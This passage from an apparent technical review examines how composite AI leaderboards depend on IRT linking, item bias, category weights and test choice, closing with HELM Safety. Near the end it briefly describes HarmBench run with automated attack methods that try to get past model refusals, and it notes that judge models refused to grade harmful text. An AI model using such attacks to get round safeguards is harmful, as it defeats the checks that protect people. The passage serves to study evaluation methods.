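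Another way to handle gaps uses only the order of the models on each item. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2025) pools items from many test sets and ranks the models tested on each item. It then uses the Plackett-Luce model to combine these partial rankings, giving every AI model a positive strength. The chance that a model comes first on an item is its strength divided by the total strength of all the models tested on that item. The chance of coming second is calculated the same way after removing the first-place model. If three models have strengths 3, 2 and 1, the chance that they finish in that order is 3/6 × 2/3, or one third.

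The method uses only the order of the models on each item, so a hard item does not count against the models that attempted it. Models that share no items can still be compared through a chain of other models, which is again a form of linking. Like other ordinal rules, the method works with scores in different units but does not use the size of the gaps between models.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on four existing leaderboards, two for language models and two for models that also process images. Its rankings agreed closely with rankings by average score, even when up to 95% of the results were missing. A compiler could therefore save up to 95% of the testing costs. The comparison is partly circular, as they admit, because they consider average scores flawed and propose to replace them, but had no other ranking of real models to check against. The mathematical guarantee that little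 data is enough also assumes that comparisons are sampled at random, whereas developers and testers choose which models to run on which tests.

### Weak links between public and in-house tests

An index that combines imported and in-house tests needs models that have been scored on both. Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an index with few such models. The company built its own version of the Epoch index from about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Because only a small number of shared tests and models connect the public and internal data, Anthropic warns that its values are not directly comparable with the public index.

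The link between the two halves is imprecise when few models are tested on both. Suppose that each shared model gives an estimate of the difference in difficulty between the halves, with a typical error of 0.5 units. The error of the link is then 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of shared models, or 0.25 with four models and 0.1 with 25, however many items each half contains. An error of 0.25 is larger than the spread of the ten best models in the data of Ho and colleagues, so it could move every model tested only on the in-house half above or below several models tested only on the public half.

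Anthropic uses its index mainly to compare its own models over time. That comparison depends less on the link, but it does depend on the choice of benchmarks, which the company names as its greatest uncertainty. A different reasonable selection could raise or lower the new model's score. To estimate the error, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview was wide, partly because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast after the turning point as before it, depending on where Anthropic put that point.

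Even public tests often have weak links between versions. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined how scores on an old test version translate into scores on a new one. A slope of 1 in this relationship means that every model's score shifts by the same amount, so the gaps between models stay the same.

| Old and new test | Shared models | Slope (95% interval) | Shared models needed to detect a 10% departure from 1 |
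|---|---|---|---|
| METR Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1 | 7 | 1.21 (1.02 to 1.39) | 31 |
| MMLU and MMLU-Pro | 6 | 0.98 (0.79 to 1.16) | 23 |

In the first row, a model with twice the time horizon of another under the old version would have about 2.3 times its horizon under the new one. An index that just shifted the old results would misplace models tested only on the old version. In the second row, the slope depends on the scale: 0.98 on the logistic scale that IRT uses and 1.31 in plain percentages. With so few shared models, Costa could reliably detect only departures of about 25%. Testers would need fewer shared models if they chose ones that cover the whole range of old scores.

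A model with results on only one test is the extreme case. CAISI rates cyber capability on an IRT-style scale that combines several benchmarks. For Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, it had results from only one benchmark, a set of 41 tasks on exploiting software flaws. NIST, the institute that houses CAISI, reports a wider confidence interval for that reason. The wider interval allows for the small number of tasks, but results from one benchmark can't show whether the model is unusually good or bad at exploits compared with other cyber skills.

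### Items that favour some models

If all the items measured a single capability, the better of two models would lead on every test, apart from chance. In the two-model example, Model A leads by 6 points on the imported items (about 3.1 standard errors), while Model B leads by 8 points on the in-house items (about 2.3 standard errors). Chance is unlikely to explain both leads, so any method that places A and B on one scale has to treat a real difference as noise.

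When this happens with a single item, psychometricians call it differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF if it is harder for one group of test takers than for another group of equal overall ability. The groups must have equal overall ability because a weaker group may do worse on an item even if the item is not biased.

The best-known dispute about DIF concerns PISA, the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds, which gives students different booklets of questions and uses IRT to put everyone on one scale. In *Analyses of Model Fit and Robustness* (2014), the statisticians Svend Kreiner and Karl Bang Christensen reanalysed the 2006 reading results. They found strong evidence that the scaling model did not fit and very strong evidence of DIF between countries, and concluded that the data did not support claims that the country ranking was robust. A defender of PISA can answer that no simple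 model fits hundreds of thousands of students exactly, and that the misfit matters only to the extent that it moves countries in the ranking.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, put that question to language models in September. Their groups are five families of open models: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. They worked with existing answers to five benchmarks, each with between 1,823 and 5,000 models, most of them variants that many different people had published. The procedure had four steps:

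1. Divide the models' publishers into two halves, so that no publisher's models help to choose the items on which they are ranked.
2. In one half, estimate each model's abilities along several dimensions without using the family names. Then measure how much easier each item is for each family than those abilities predict.
3. Within each subject and band of difficulty, keep the half of the items with the smallest differences between families, and weight them so that every subject and band counts as much as before.
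4. Rank the models of the other half on these items, then swap the halves and repeat.

Any half-length test would reverse some close pairs by chance, so Zheng and Yang drew 1,000 random sets of the same size and make-up for comparison. The reversal rates below cover pairs from different families whose scores on the full test differed by at most one percentage point.

| Benchmark | Tau between full and low-DIF ranking | Close pairs reversed, low-DIF items | Close pairs reversed, random items (median) |
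|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.915 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The overall order hardly changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families switched places. Among close pairs, scoring on the low-DIF items reversed far more than scoring on random items did on four of the five benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a close pair's order on the full test predicted its order on the low-DIF items little better than chance. WinoGrande is the exception because random halves of it already reverse a third of the close pairs.

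Model family explains only part of the effect, because close pairs within the same family also reversed about 10 percentage points more often on high-DIF items than on random items. No family gained on every benchmark, so the results do not point to a general bias towards one family. With another method of estimating abilities, the excess on the four benchmarks fell to between 7.5 and 23.1 points, so the evidence that it exists is stronger than the evidence for its exact size. Zheng and Yang also found no type of content that reliably distinguished the high-DIF items. All five tests are fixed sets of mostly short questions, and the long agent tasks in current composites may behave differently.

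The study does not establish that the low-DIF ranking is better, and Zheng and Yang do not recommend deleting the other items. Suppose the compiler in the two-model example finds 100 imported items that favour A's family. A answers 95 of them correctly and B answers 75. If the compiler deletes them, A's imported score is 89.0% and B's is 85.8%. With the sources still weighted 60% and 40%, B now leads 74.7 to 73.4. Deleting the items is fair if they reward an irrelevant habit, such as familiarity with one style of answer options. But if they are chemistry questions and A knows more chemistry, the deletion removes evidence of a real strength. Statistics can identify such items, but someone has to read them and decide what the test should measure.

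### Leaving out one source at a time

Compilers who cannot fit an IRT model can still check how much the ranking depends on any one source, as Linzmayer and colleagues did for AcuityBench. Physicians had put most of the cases from its five sources onto one four-level urgency scale, from staying at home to going to an emergency department. The shared scale gives the answers a common meaning but does not make the sources equally hard. The ranking uses the 527 cases with a single agreed level.

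| Source left out | Cases removed | Tau with the full ranking | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 250 | 0.848 | 3 places |
| PMR-Reddit | 180 | 0.758 | 5 places |
| Ramaswamy | 44 | 0.970 | 1 place |
| Semigran | 34 | 0.970 | 1 place |
| PMR-Synthetic | 19 | 0.970 | 1 place |

Twelve models make 66 pairs, so a tau of 0.970 means one pair switched order and a tau of 0.758 means eight did. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first and Llama 3.3 70B last in every version. GPT-5-mini moved the most, falling from third to eighth without the Reddit cases.

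The accuracies by source explain the fall. GPT-5-mini was second best on the Reddit cases, with 78.3%. Removing them barely changes its accuracy, from 78.0% to 77.8%, but raises its rivals' scores because those cases were the hardest for them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, goes from 70.8% to 79.5%. The models from third to eighth place are then only 11 correct answers apart on 347 cases, or about 3 points, while each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The five-place drop therefore happened within a group that the test could barely separate.

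The small sources may also appear to have little effect on the ranking simply because they are small. Nineteen cases out of 527 cannot change it much, whatever they measure. Random sets like Zheng and Yang's could separate the effect of a source's size from the effect of its content. If removing 180 cases at random also produced a tau of about 0.76, the result would reflect the shorter test. Removing the Reddit cases would have to produce a lower tau than removing as many random cases to show that they measure something different. Linzmayer and colleagues do not report this comparison.

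### Four scales in place of one

If a single scale's errors follow a pattern, adding scales may capture it. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did the reverse. They cite a related analysis of largely the same data, in which two components explained most of the variation. The first resembled general capability, and the second separated models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics from those with the opposite profile.

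Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cyber tasks on the same scale as its general index. For example, a model with a general value of 155 and a mathematics value of 160 has mathematics scores typical of a model with a general value of 160.

A four-axis version of the Epoch index, from the summer of 2026, goes further. Its axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. A benchmark can draw on all four skills in different proportions:

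Expected score = logistic(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − difficulty)

Each θ is the model's level in one skill, and each a is how much the benchmark depends on that skill. The full version also allows for lucky guesses. Two models can now rank in opposite orders on two benchmarks without either result counting as noise. In the two-model example, A would be stronger in the skill that the imported items mostly require, and B in the skill that the in-house items require.

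The four-axis version predicts held-out scores much better than a single axis does. But it has many more unknowns, and only about 6% of the possible results exist. Repeated runs of the program using only the scores produced different sets of axes. The runs produced matching axes only after the researchers added two assumptions: that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed 18 older or smaller models differently on the agent axis. On the axis for older question-answering tests, the positions of recent models come mostly from the assumptions, because hardly anyone still runs those tests on them.

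## How much category weights decide the order

Scoring models on several axes preserves differences that are treated as noise on a single scale. A single ranking still requires combining the axes into one number, and if neither of two models leads on every axis, the weights determine which ranks higher.

### The tipping weight

In the two-model example, Model A leads by 6 points on the imported items (90% to 84%) and Model B leads by 8 points on the in-house ones (58% to 50%). If the imported items carry a share w of the weight, A's overall lead is

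Lead = 6w − 8(1 − w) = 14w − 8

The lead is zero when w is 8/14, so A comes first only if the imported items carry more than 57.1% of the weight. Pooling the items gives them 60% and averaging by source gives them 50%. These two weights fall on either side of the tipping weight, which is why the two procedures disagree. For any two categories in which different models lead, the calculation is

Tipping weight = rival's lead in the other category ÷ sum of the two leads

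The tipping weight is an estimate because it is calculated from the two leads, which are themselves estimates. If the models' errors are unrelated, A's lead on the imported items has a standard error of 1.9 points and B's lead on the in-house items has a standard error of 3.5 points. The tipping weight then has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so it remains uncertain which model should come first even when the correct category weights are known exactly.

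If one model leads in every category, no set of positive weights can put it behind. Otherwise, a reader can work out what a small change in the weights would do. Moving weight from one category to another changes a model's lead over a rival by

Change = weight moved × (lead in the category that gains − lead in the category that loses)

For example, if a compiler moves 5% of the total weight from a category where a model trails a rival by 10 points to one where it leads by 10, the model gains one point on that rival.

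### Stated weight and effective weight

A component's stated weight is not the share of the ranking that it determines. If all models score the same on a component, it adds the same amount to every total and cannot affect the order. The effective weight takes this into account:

Effective weight = stated weight × covariance of the component with the composite ÷ variance of the composite

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and covariance measures how strongly two sets of scores rise and fall together. The components' effective weights add up to 1.

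Suppose two uncorrelated components each have a stated weight of 50%, and models' scores have a standard deviation of 1 point on one and 10 points on the other. The variance of the composite is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 100 = 25.25. The component with the smaller spread contributes 0.25 of this, so its effective weight is about 1% and the other's is about 99%. To give them equal influence, the compiler would have to raise the stated weight of the component with the smaller spread to about 91%.

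If the components correlate at 0.79, the average that Zhu found on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the narrow component's effective weight rises to about 8%. Most of this weight reflects its agreement with the wide component. A high effective weight therefore does not prove that removing the component would change the order.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and Rankings*, drew this distinction between stated weight and real importance for composites such as country and university rankings. An AI benchmark from 2026 shows how far the two can diverge. In Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026), in *StoreBench*, seven models each ran a simulated online clothing shop. The total score combines the shop's financial result, its reliability in shipping orders and handling returns, and continuity, the share of working periods that the model attended. The published averages imply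 these effective weights:

| Component | Range across the seven models | Stated weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 0.226 to 0.614 | 70% | 87% |
| Reliability | 0.644 to 0.852 | 20% | 13% |
| Continuity | 1.000 for every model | 10% | 0% |

Continuity has no influence on the order because every model attended every period. Adding a model that quit early would give Continuity some influence, so the effective weights depend on which models are ranked.

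Effective weights also change as models improve. A saturated test keeps its stated weight but separates the leading models less and less. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, an instruction-following test, from its Intelligence Index in June for this reason. It removed GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, in September.

A compiler can bring stated and effective weights closer together by rescaling every component to the same spread. But the order of two models then depends on the other models in the ranking, as it does when the compiler rescales each component from 0 to 1. Rescaling also gives luck more influence when models differ by only a point on a saturated test and most of that difference is luck, because it stretches the differences to match those on the other tests.

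### Redundant components

Two components that rank models almost identically give extra weight to whatever they share. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, looked for such overlap in the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, using scores for 4,576 models on six tests. Their measure, effective dimensionality, starts from the shares of variation along each principal component:

Effective dimensionality = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

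The result is 1 if one component explains all the variation and 6 if six components explain equal shares. On the leaderboard, the first component explained 75.6% of the variation and the result was 1.7, so the six tests behaved like 1.7 independent ones. Across seven groups of models, the result ranged from 1.5 to 2.2. Sha and Zhao treat it as a screening statistic, not a literal count of abilities.

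The clearest overlap was between BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, whose rankings had a correlation of 0.96. Each has a sixth of the weight, so whatever both measure gets a third. Splitting the imported items into two sets had the same effect in the two-model example, raising their combined weight to 67%, above the tipping weight.

Category names are a poor guide to overlap. Sha and Zhao found that the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, which range from physics to the humanities, had an average rank correlation of 0.95, so changing their weights would hardly affect the ranking. The 20 categories in a test of how models call software functions formed only seven groups. But tests that rank models similarly may measure different abilities, since today's models may have improved at both together. A compiler who merges two such tests could miss a future model that is good at only one of them.

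Dropping MMLU-Pro from the leaderboard changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, so the test added almost no independent information. The new ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.946 with the old one, which means 97% of model pairs kept their order, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. However, the leader fell to fourth, a variant of Qwen2.5-72B took first place, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

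Part of this movement probably comes from the change in weights rather than from lost information. MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard are similar tests, and removing MMLU-Pro cuts the weight on what they both measure from a third to a fifth. Each of the other four tests rises from a sixth to a fifth. Dropping MMLU-Pro but giving BIG-Bench Hard the weight of both would show how much of the movement remains.

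### Random weights

Sha and Zhao also drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six tests and counted how often the leader under equal weights lost first place. They varied how unequal the weights were by changing one setting of the Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random shares that add up to 1. That setting determines the second column.

| Random weights | Typical distance of a test's weight from 16.7% | Weightings with a new leader |
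|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 5 points | 12% |
| Moderately varied | 7 points | 19% |
| All combinations equally likely | 14 points | 38% |
| Mostly on one or two tests | 29 points | 63% |

When all combinations of weights were equally likely, 23 models reached first place at least once. Sha and Zhao conclude that the top spot depends on a conventional choice of weights. They add that the leader under equal weights ranks 441st on the mathematics test.

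The same figures also support a milder view of how much the weights matter. With all combinations of weights treated as equally likely, one model out of 4,576 kept first place in 62% of them, including many that nobody would choose. Its rank of 441st in mathematics is still in the top tenth. Many entries on this leaderboard are variants of the same few models, so a new leader may differ only slightly from the old one. Counting changes in the lead does not show how much a reader would lose by choosing the old leader.

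The two-model example is less stable than the leaderboard. If every division of weight between the sources is equally likely, A leads in 43% of cases and B in 57%. If the weights stay near equal, using the setting from the first row of the table, A still leads in about a quarter of cases.

The choice of tests can matter as much as the weights, since dropping a test amounts to giving it a weight of zero. When Sha and Zhao kept four of the six tests, tau with the full ranking was between 0.764 and 0.943, depending on which four they kept. With just the tests of mathematics, instruction following and reasoning about long stories, tau was 0.837 and only five of the original top ten stayed in the top ten. Sha and Zhao argue that choosing tests affects the ranking more than weighting them does. This is plausible but hard to confirm from their figures, because they report tau for the subsets but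 changes of leader for the random weights.

Weights probably matter most near the top of the ranking. Sha and Zhao sorted the models by total score, recalculated effective dimensionality for groups of 500, and found that it was 2.65 among the weakest models, 1.40 in the upper middle and 2.52 among the strongest. The six tests therefore agreed less about the strongest models than about those just below them. Sha and Zhao suggest that the strongest models came from developers with different priorities, such as reasoning or following instructions.

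### A ceiling on what a composite can represent

When two tests disagree, no set of weights makes their composite a good guide to both. Sha and Zhao prove how good it can be. If the two tests have equal spreads and a correlation of r, the composite can correlate with both at no more than

Ceiling = √((1 + r) / 2)

Equal weights reach this limit. If each test has a variance of 1, the covariance of either test with their sum is 1 + r, and the sum has a variance of 2 + 2r. Dividing the covariance by the square root of that variance gives the formula. Moving weight towards one test raises the composite's correlation with that test but lowers its correlation with the other.

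| Pair of tests | Correlation between the tests | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Mathematics and long stories, all 4,576 models | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Two unrelated tests | 0 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics and long stories, 188 selected models | −0.64 | 0.42 |

The formula is for ordinary correlations, whereas the figures for real tests are rank correlations, so their ceilings are approximate.

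The second and fourth rows cover the same two tests. Across all the models, those better at mathematics also tended to be better at reasoning about long stories. The relationship was reversed among the 188 models with public scores for every subtask, which include an unusually large share of well-known models. Model size explains part of the difference, because larger models tend to do better at everything and the full set has a different mix of sizes. But the correlation among the 188 models was still about −0.63 after correcting for size, so the way these models were selected or trained may also matter.

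The negative figure therefore applies to one selection of models and not to the two abilities in general. It does show that a composite can work well for a large leaderboard but badly for a shortlist taken from it, such as the few well-known models a buyer is comparing.

### The Artificial Analysis index in 2026

Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index several times in 2026, which provides a rough natural experiment on a current ranking. The category weights below come from the company's published version history and component weights. It called the first category Agents until October.

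| Version | Knowledge Work | Coding | Science | General | Main changes in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | Added GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt; removed three tests |
| 4.1, June | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% | Replaced three agent tests with new versions; removed IFBench |
| 4.2, September | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf; removed GPQA Diamond |
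| 4.3, September | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | Replaced two agent tests |
| 5.0, October | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | Added three tests; removed four |

After the year's changes, the category weights were the same as at the start, but the tests were different. GDPval-AA, a test of office work, had the largest weight in June at 20%. Its weight fell to 10% in September, and it was removed from the index in October. None of the ten tests in version 4.0 remains in the current index in its original form.

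Totals from different versions are not comparable. The highest score was 73 before version 4.0 and 50 after it, according to *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, The Decoder's news report on the launch. Raschka therefore records the date of each set of scores in his gallery of models.

The change from version 4.0 to 4.1 is the most useful for studying the order of models, because the company's announcements give scores for seven models under both versions. For version 4.0, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.8 had 61.4 points, 1.2 more than GPT-5.5. *MiniMax-M3* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives scores for three open-weight models, and *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer scores come from the launch announcement for version 4.1 in June.

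| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Approximate fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 46 | 11 |
| MiniMax M3 | 55 | 44 | 11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | 11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 54 | 42 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 | 8 |

The top two models fell by about the same amount and kept their order. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell less than the other open-weight models, so it tied MiniMax M3 after rounding and passed Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Of the 21 pairs of models, 17 kept their order, two switched and two were tied in one version or the other. This gives a tau of 0.71 if ties count as neither kept nor reversed. Some of these changes may be tiny, because scores that round to 43 and 44 can be almost equal.

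Changed category weights are unlikely to be the main cause. Version 4.1 moved 9% of the weight into the agent category. By the formula for moving weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro could gain 3 points on MiniMax M3 this way only if its lead in agent tasks exceeded its average lead elsewhere by about 33 points. Claude Opus 4.8's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from about 4 points to 10, which would require a difference of around 60 points. Differences that large are implausible for models with such similar total scores.

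The new tests are a more likely explanation. The three tests that Artificial Analysis upgraded carried half the weight of version 4.1 (20% for GDPval-AA v2, 16% for Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 14% for the customer-service test τ³-Bench Banking). The company also shifted the GDPval-AA rating scale so that human performance equals 1,000. Claude Opus 4.8's rating fell from 1,890 to 1,638 and GPT-5.5's from 1,769 to 1,531. Part of the general fall in the index may therefore come from the change of scale rather than harder tasks.

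This calculation covers only weight that moved between categories. Weight also moved within them, most clearly when IFBench left the General category. MiniMax M3 had scored 83% on that test, so its removal may have lowered the model's ranking. Fully separating the effect of changed weights from that of changed tests requires combining the new component scores with the old weights, and no 2026 version changed only the weights. Version 4.3 kept all the weights of version 4.2 but replaced tests that carried 15% of the total, so comparing rankings from just before and just after that release would isolate the effect of the new tests.

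### Rankings that hardly changed

Some compilers have tried other weights and found almost the same order. Raghuvanshi and colleagues ranked the seven shop managers under their standard weights, then with 50% on business and 40% on reliability, and then on business alone. Only one pair switched places. Gemini 3.8 Flash led GPT-5.6 Sol 0.552 to 0.538 under the standard weights but trailed 0.608 to 0.619 when reliability counted for more.

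The order is this stable because in 20 of the 21 pairs, the higher-ranked model scored better on both business and reliability, and all models tied on continuity, so no positive weights could reverse them. In the remaining pair, Gemini 3.8 Flash led GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.042 on business but trailed it by 0.080 on reliability. If continuity keeps its 10%, Gemini ranks above GPT only when business has more than 59% of the total weight.

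The weights barely affect the order of the models, but they matter more for the finding that human experts outscored every model. The experts scored 0.708 on the same tasks, just ahead of the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 0.700. The experts were more reliable, but DeepSeek's shops did slightly better financially, by 0.614 to 0.599. With continuity at 10%, DeepSeek moves ahead once business has more than 77% of the weight, not far above the 70% that the benchmark uses. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the experts' score uses one selected result per task, while each model's score averages three attempts.

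*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four inexpensive models in ten psychology experiments, which the models took part in through a web browser. The total score gives 15% to finishing the experiment, 35% to accuracy and 50% to behaving as people typically do, such as cooperating with a partner who has just cooperated. Three other weightings, including one that counted only human-like behaviour, left the order unchanged. The four totals were 58.6, 44.2, 36.1 and 26.4, so the closest two models were about eight points apart.

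That order did change when Fernandez and colleagues averaged only the sessions with enough data to measure behaviour. The standard total counts every session, including the many that ended early. With the narrower average, the last two models switched places, with the Qwen model scoring 48.3 and GPT-5.4 nano 45.7. The Qwen model had finished few experiments but did about as well as its rivals when it produced enough data. The treatment of unfinished sessions therefore affected the order more than the weights did.

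Both studies compared few models, and the gaps between them were mostly wide. Their components describe different aspects of the same sessions, whereas a typical composite combines separate tests. The results are good evidence that weights have little effect on the order when one model is better at nearly everything, but weak evidence about the top of a large leaderboard, where Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for instance, were 1.2 points apart.

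### Weights that readers choose

Weights have a clear meaning for someone who knows what they will use a model for. If each score is a success rate and each weight is the share of the user's work in that category, the composite is the share of the work that the model should complete. If 30% of a user's tasks resemble the imported items and 70% resemble the in-house ones, Model A should complete 62% of them and Model B 65.8%, so B is the better choice, provided that failures are equally serious in both categories. A compiler who publishes one ranking for everybody has no such mix of tasks on which to base the weights.

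Some compilers take the weights from an outside source. According to Vyas's personal benchmark page, the Vals AI Index weights finance and law by their contribution to the US economy, about $2 trillion for finance and $360 billion for law. This replaces the compiler's opinion with a public statistic, but the size of an industry does not measure how much of its work people give to AI models.

A reader can also combine existing benchmark scores alone, as Vyas does on a page that weights the Artificial Analysis index at 40%, a Vals index at 40% and the visual-puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 at 20%. The page adds the Epoch Capabilities Index for models that have a score on it. Vyas first rescales the Epoch scores to match the average and spread of the other three combined, so that their units alone don't give them a large effective weight.

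*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets readers set their own weights for the ranking on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The study used 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. Each topic counted in proportion to the number of prompts visitors had sent about it, because nobody had chosen weights. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI. More than 1,000 were simple greetings, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those.

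The order of the models depended on the topic. Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts into 53 categories and compared the ranking in each with the overall ranking. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics.

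Users of the tool pick categories, set their weights and see the ranking change immediately. They can also open sample prompts to check whether a category resembles their own work, which its name may not make clear. Ten people who had developed or evaluated AI models tried the tool in individual interviews, and Jung and colleagues report that it seemed to make the evaluation more transparent. A study of that size can show how people use such a tool, but not whether they end up with better models.

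Narrow categories make rankings more relevant but less certain. MiniMax-M1 had 138 wins and 30 losses in mathematics, a win rate of 82% with a standard error of about 3 points. When Jung and colleagues divided the prompts into more, smaller groups, the groups had clearer subjects, but the models' scores within them overlapped more often.

Freedom to choose weights also helps developers who want to advertise a first-place ranking. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, each of 23 models could have claimed first place under some random weighting. Readers can protect themselves by setting their weights before they look at the ranking, but a developer has no reason to do so. Allouah and Duchi showed that letting users request results under any weights can also shorten the useful life of a hidden test.

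A compiler can give readers much of the benefit of an interactive tool by publishing the tipping weight for each pair of neighbours in the ranking. For the two-model example, the compiler would only need to state that A leads if imported items carry more than 57.1% of the weight, and give the standard error of 13 points. With more than two categories there is no single tipping weight, but the compiler can report the smallest change from the official weights that would reverse each pair.

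## Whether there is a single safety ranking to reproduce

Weights matter less when the tests in a ranking mostly agree, as capability tests do. Safety tests agree less, and some reward opposite behaviour. A model that refuses more requests tends to do better on a test of harmful requests and worse on a test of harmless requests that look harmful. The order of models then depends on how whoever compiles the ranking weighs the two kinds of mistake.

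### HELM Safety's five imported tests

Stanford's HELM project released HELM Safety, which consists entirely of imported tests, in November 2024. Kaiyom and colleagues built it because developers were reporting results on few safety benchmarks, and different developers used different ones. They cite a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 but found that evaluations of leading models had used only 12 of them by March 2024.

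| Component | What it tests | Items in the set |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Whether a model relies on stereotypes about social groups | 58,492 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Whether it refuses plainly harmful requests | 100 |
| HarmBench | Whether it refuses a wider range of harmful requests | 321 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Whether it stays harmless when testers try to provoke it | 38,961 |
| XSTest | Whether it refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that look similar | 450 |

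BBQ is multiple-choice, so a program can mark it. On the other four components, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each rate how harmless an answer is, and the score is the mean of their ratings. The total is the unweighted mean of the five component scores, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means safer. Each component therefore counts for 20% of the total, and a single SimpleSafetyTests prompt counts for 0.2%.

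A model that refused every request would score almost perfectly on SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench and AnthropicRedTeam, which together make up 60% of the weight. Only XSTest directly penalises needless refusal.

Both judges are among the 24 models in the ranking. Kaiyom and colleagues chose them partly because other candidates often refused to grade harmful text. On one model's HarmBench answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a usable grade only 72.8% of the time, while GPT-4o always did. Missing grades can make an unsafe model look better. For example, if 40 of a model's 100 answers are harmful and the judge refuses to grade 27 of them, 73 graded answers remain, of which 60 are safe. If the compiler drops the ungraded answers, the model's score rises from 60% to 82%.

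### The same requests under another protocol

Someone compiling a ranking can import a test's items without its protocol, meaning how the tester presents the items and grades the answers. AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page on a Stanford site that collects benchmark results item by item, describes an example. HELM puts each HarmBench request to the model directly and uses its own grader. The original evaluation combined the requests with 16 attack methods, which try to get around a model's refusals, and graded the answers with a classifier based on Llama 2.

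HELM changed SimpleSafetyTests too. According to AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, HELM runs it without a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the conversation), whereas its creators tested each model under two system-prompt conditions and labelled the answers by hand. HELM's versions of both tests are therefore re-implementations. For HarmBench, HELM measures whether a model refuses a plain request, while the original measured whether the model still refuses when someone makes a determined attempt to get around the refusal.

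Kaiyom and colleagues ran nine models both ways, using one automated attack method. Their scores show how much the order can change.

| Model | Direct requests | Place | Under attack | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 | 1 | 0.879 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.913 | 2 | 0.625 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.898 | 3 | 0.602 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.849 | 4 | 0.765 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.829 | 5 | 0.622 | 5 |
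| Llama 3 8B | 0.727 | 6 | 0.630 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.640 | 7 | 0.483 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.633 | 8 | 0.281 | 9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.451 | 9 | 0.314 | 8 |

Seven of the 36 pairs switched places, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.61. Chance could explain some of the switches, since the models in third, fourth and fifth place under attack are less than a point apart, but it is unlikely to explain all of them. GPT-4o mini trailed Claude 3 Haiku by 6.4 points on direct requests but led it by 14 points under attack. With about 300 prompts, each of those leads is at least 2.5 standard errors.

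Either order could appear on a leaderboard under the name HarmBench without being a mistake. Direct requests are closer to what an ordinary user might type, and attacks to what a determined wrongdoer would do. The comparison covers only one attack method, so it does not show what order the original 16 would produce.

AIMS marks both HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests as saturated, so the order at the top of HELM Safety depends mainly on the other three components.

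### Three factors in eight benchmarks

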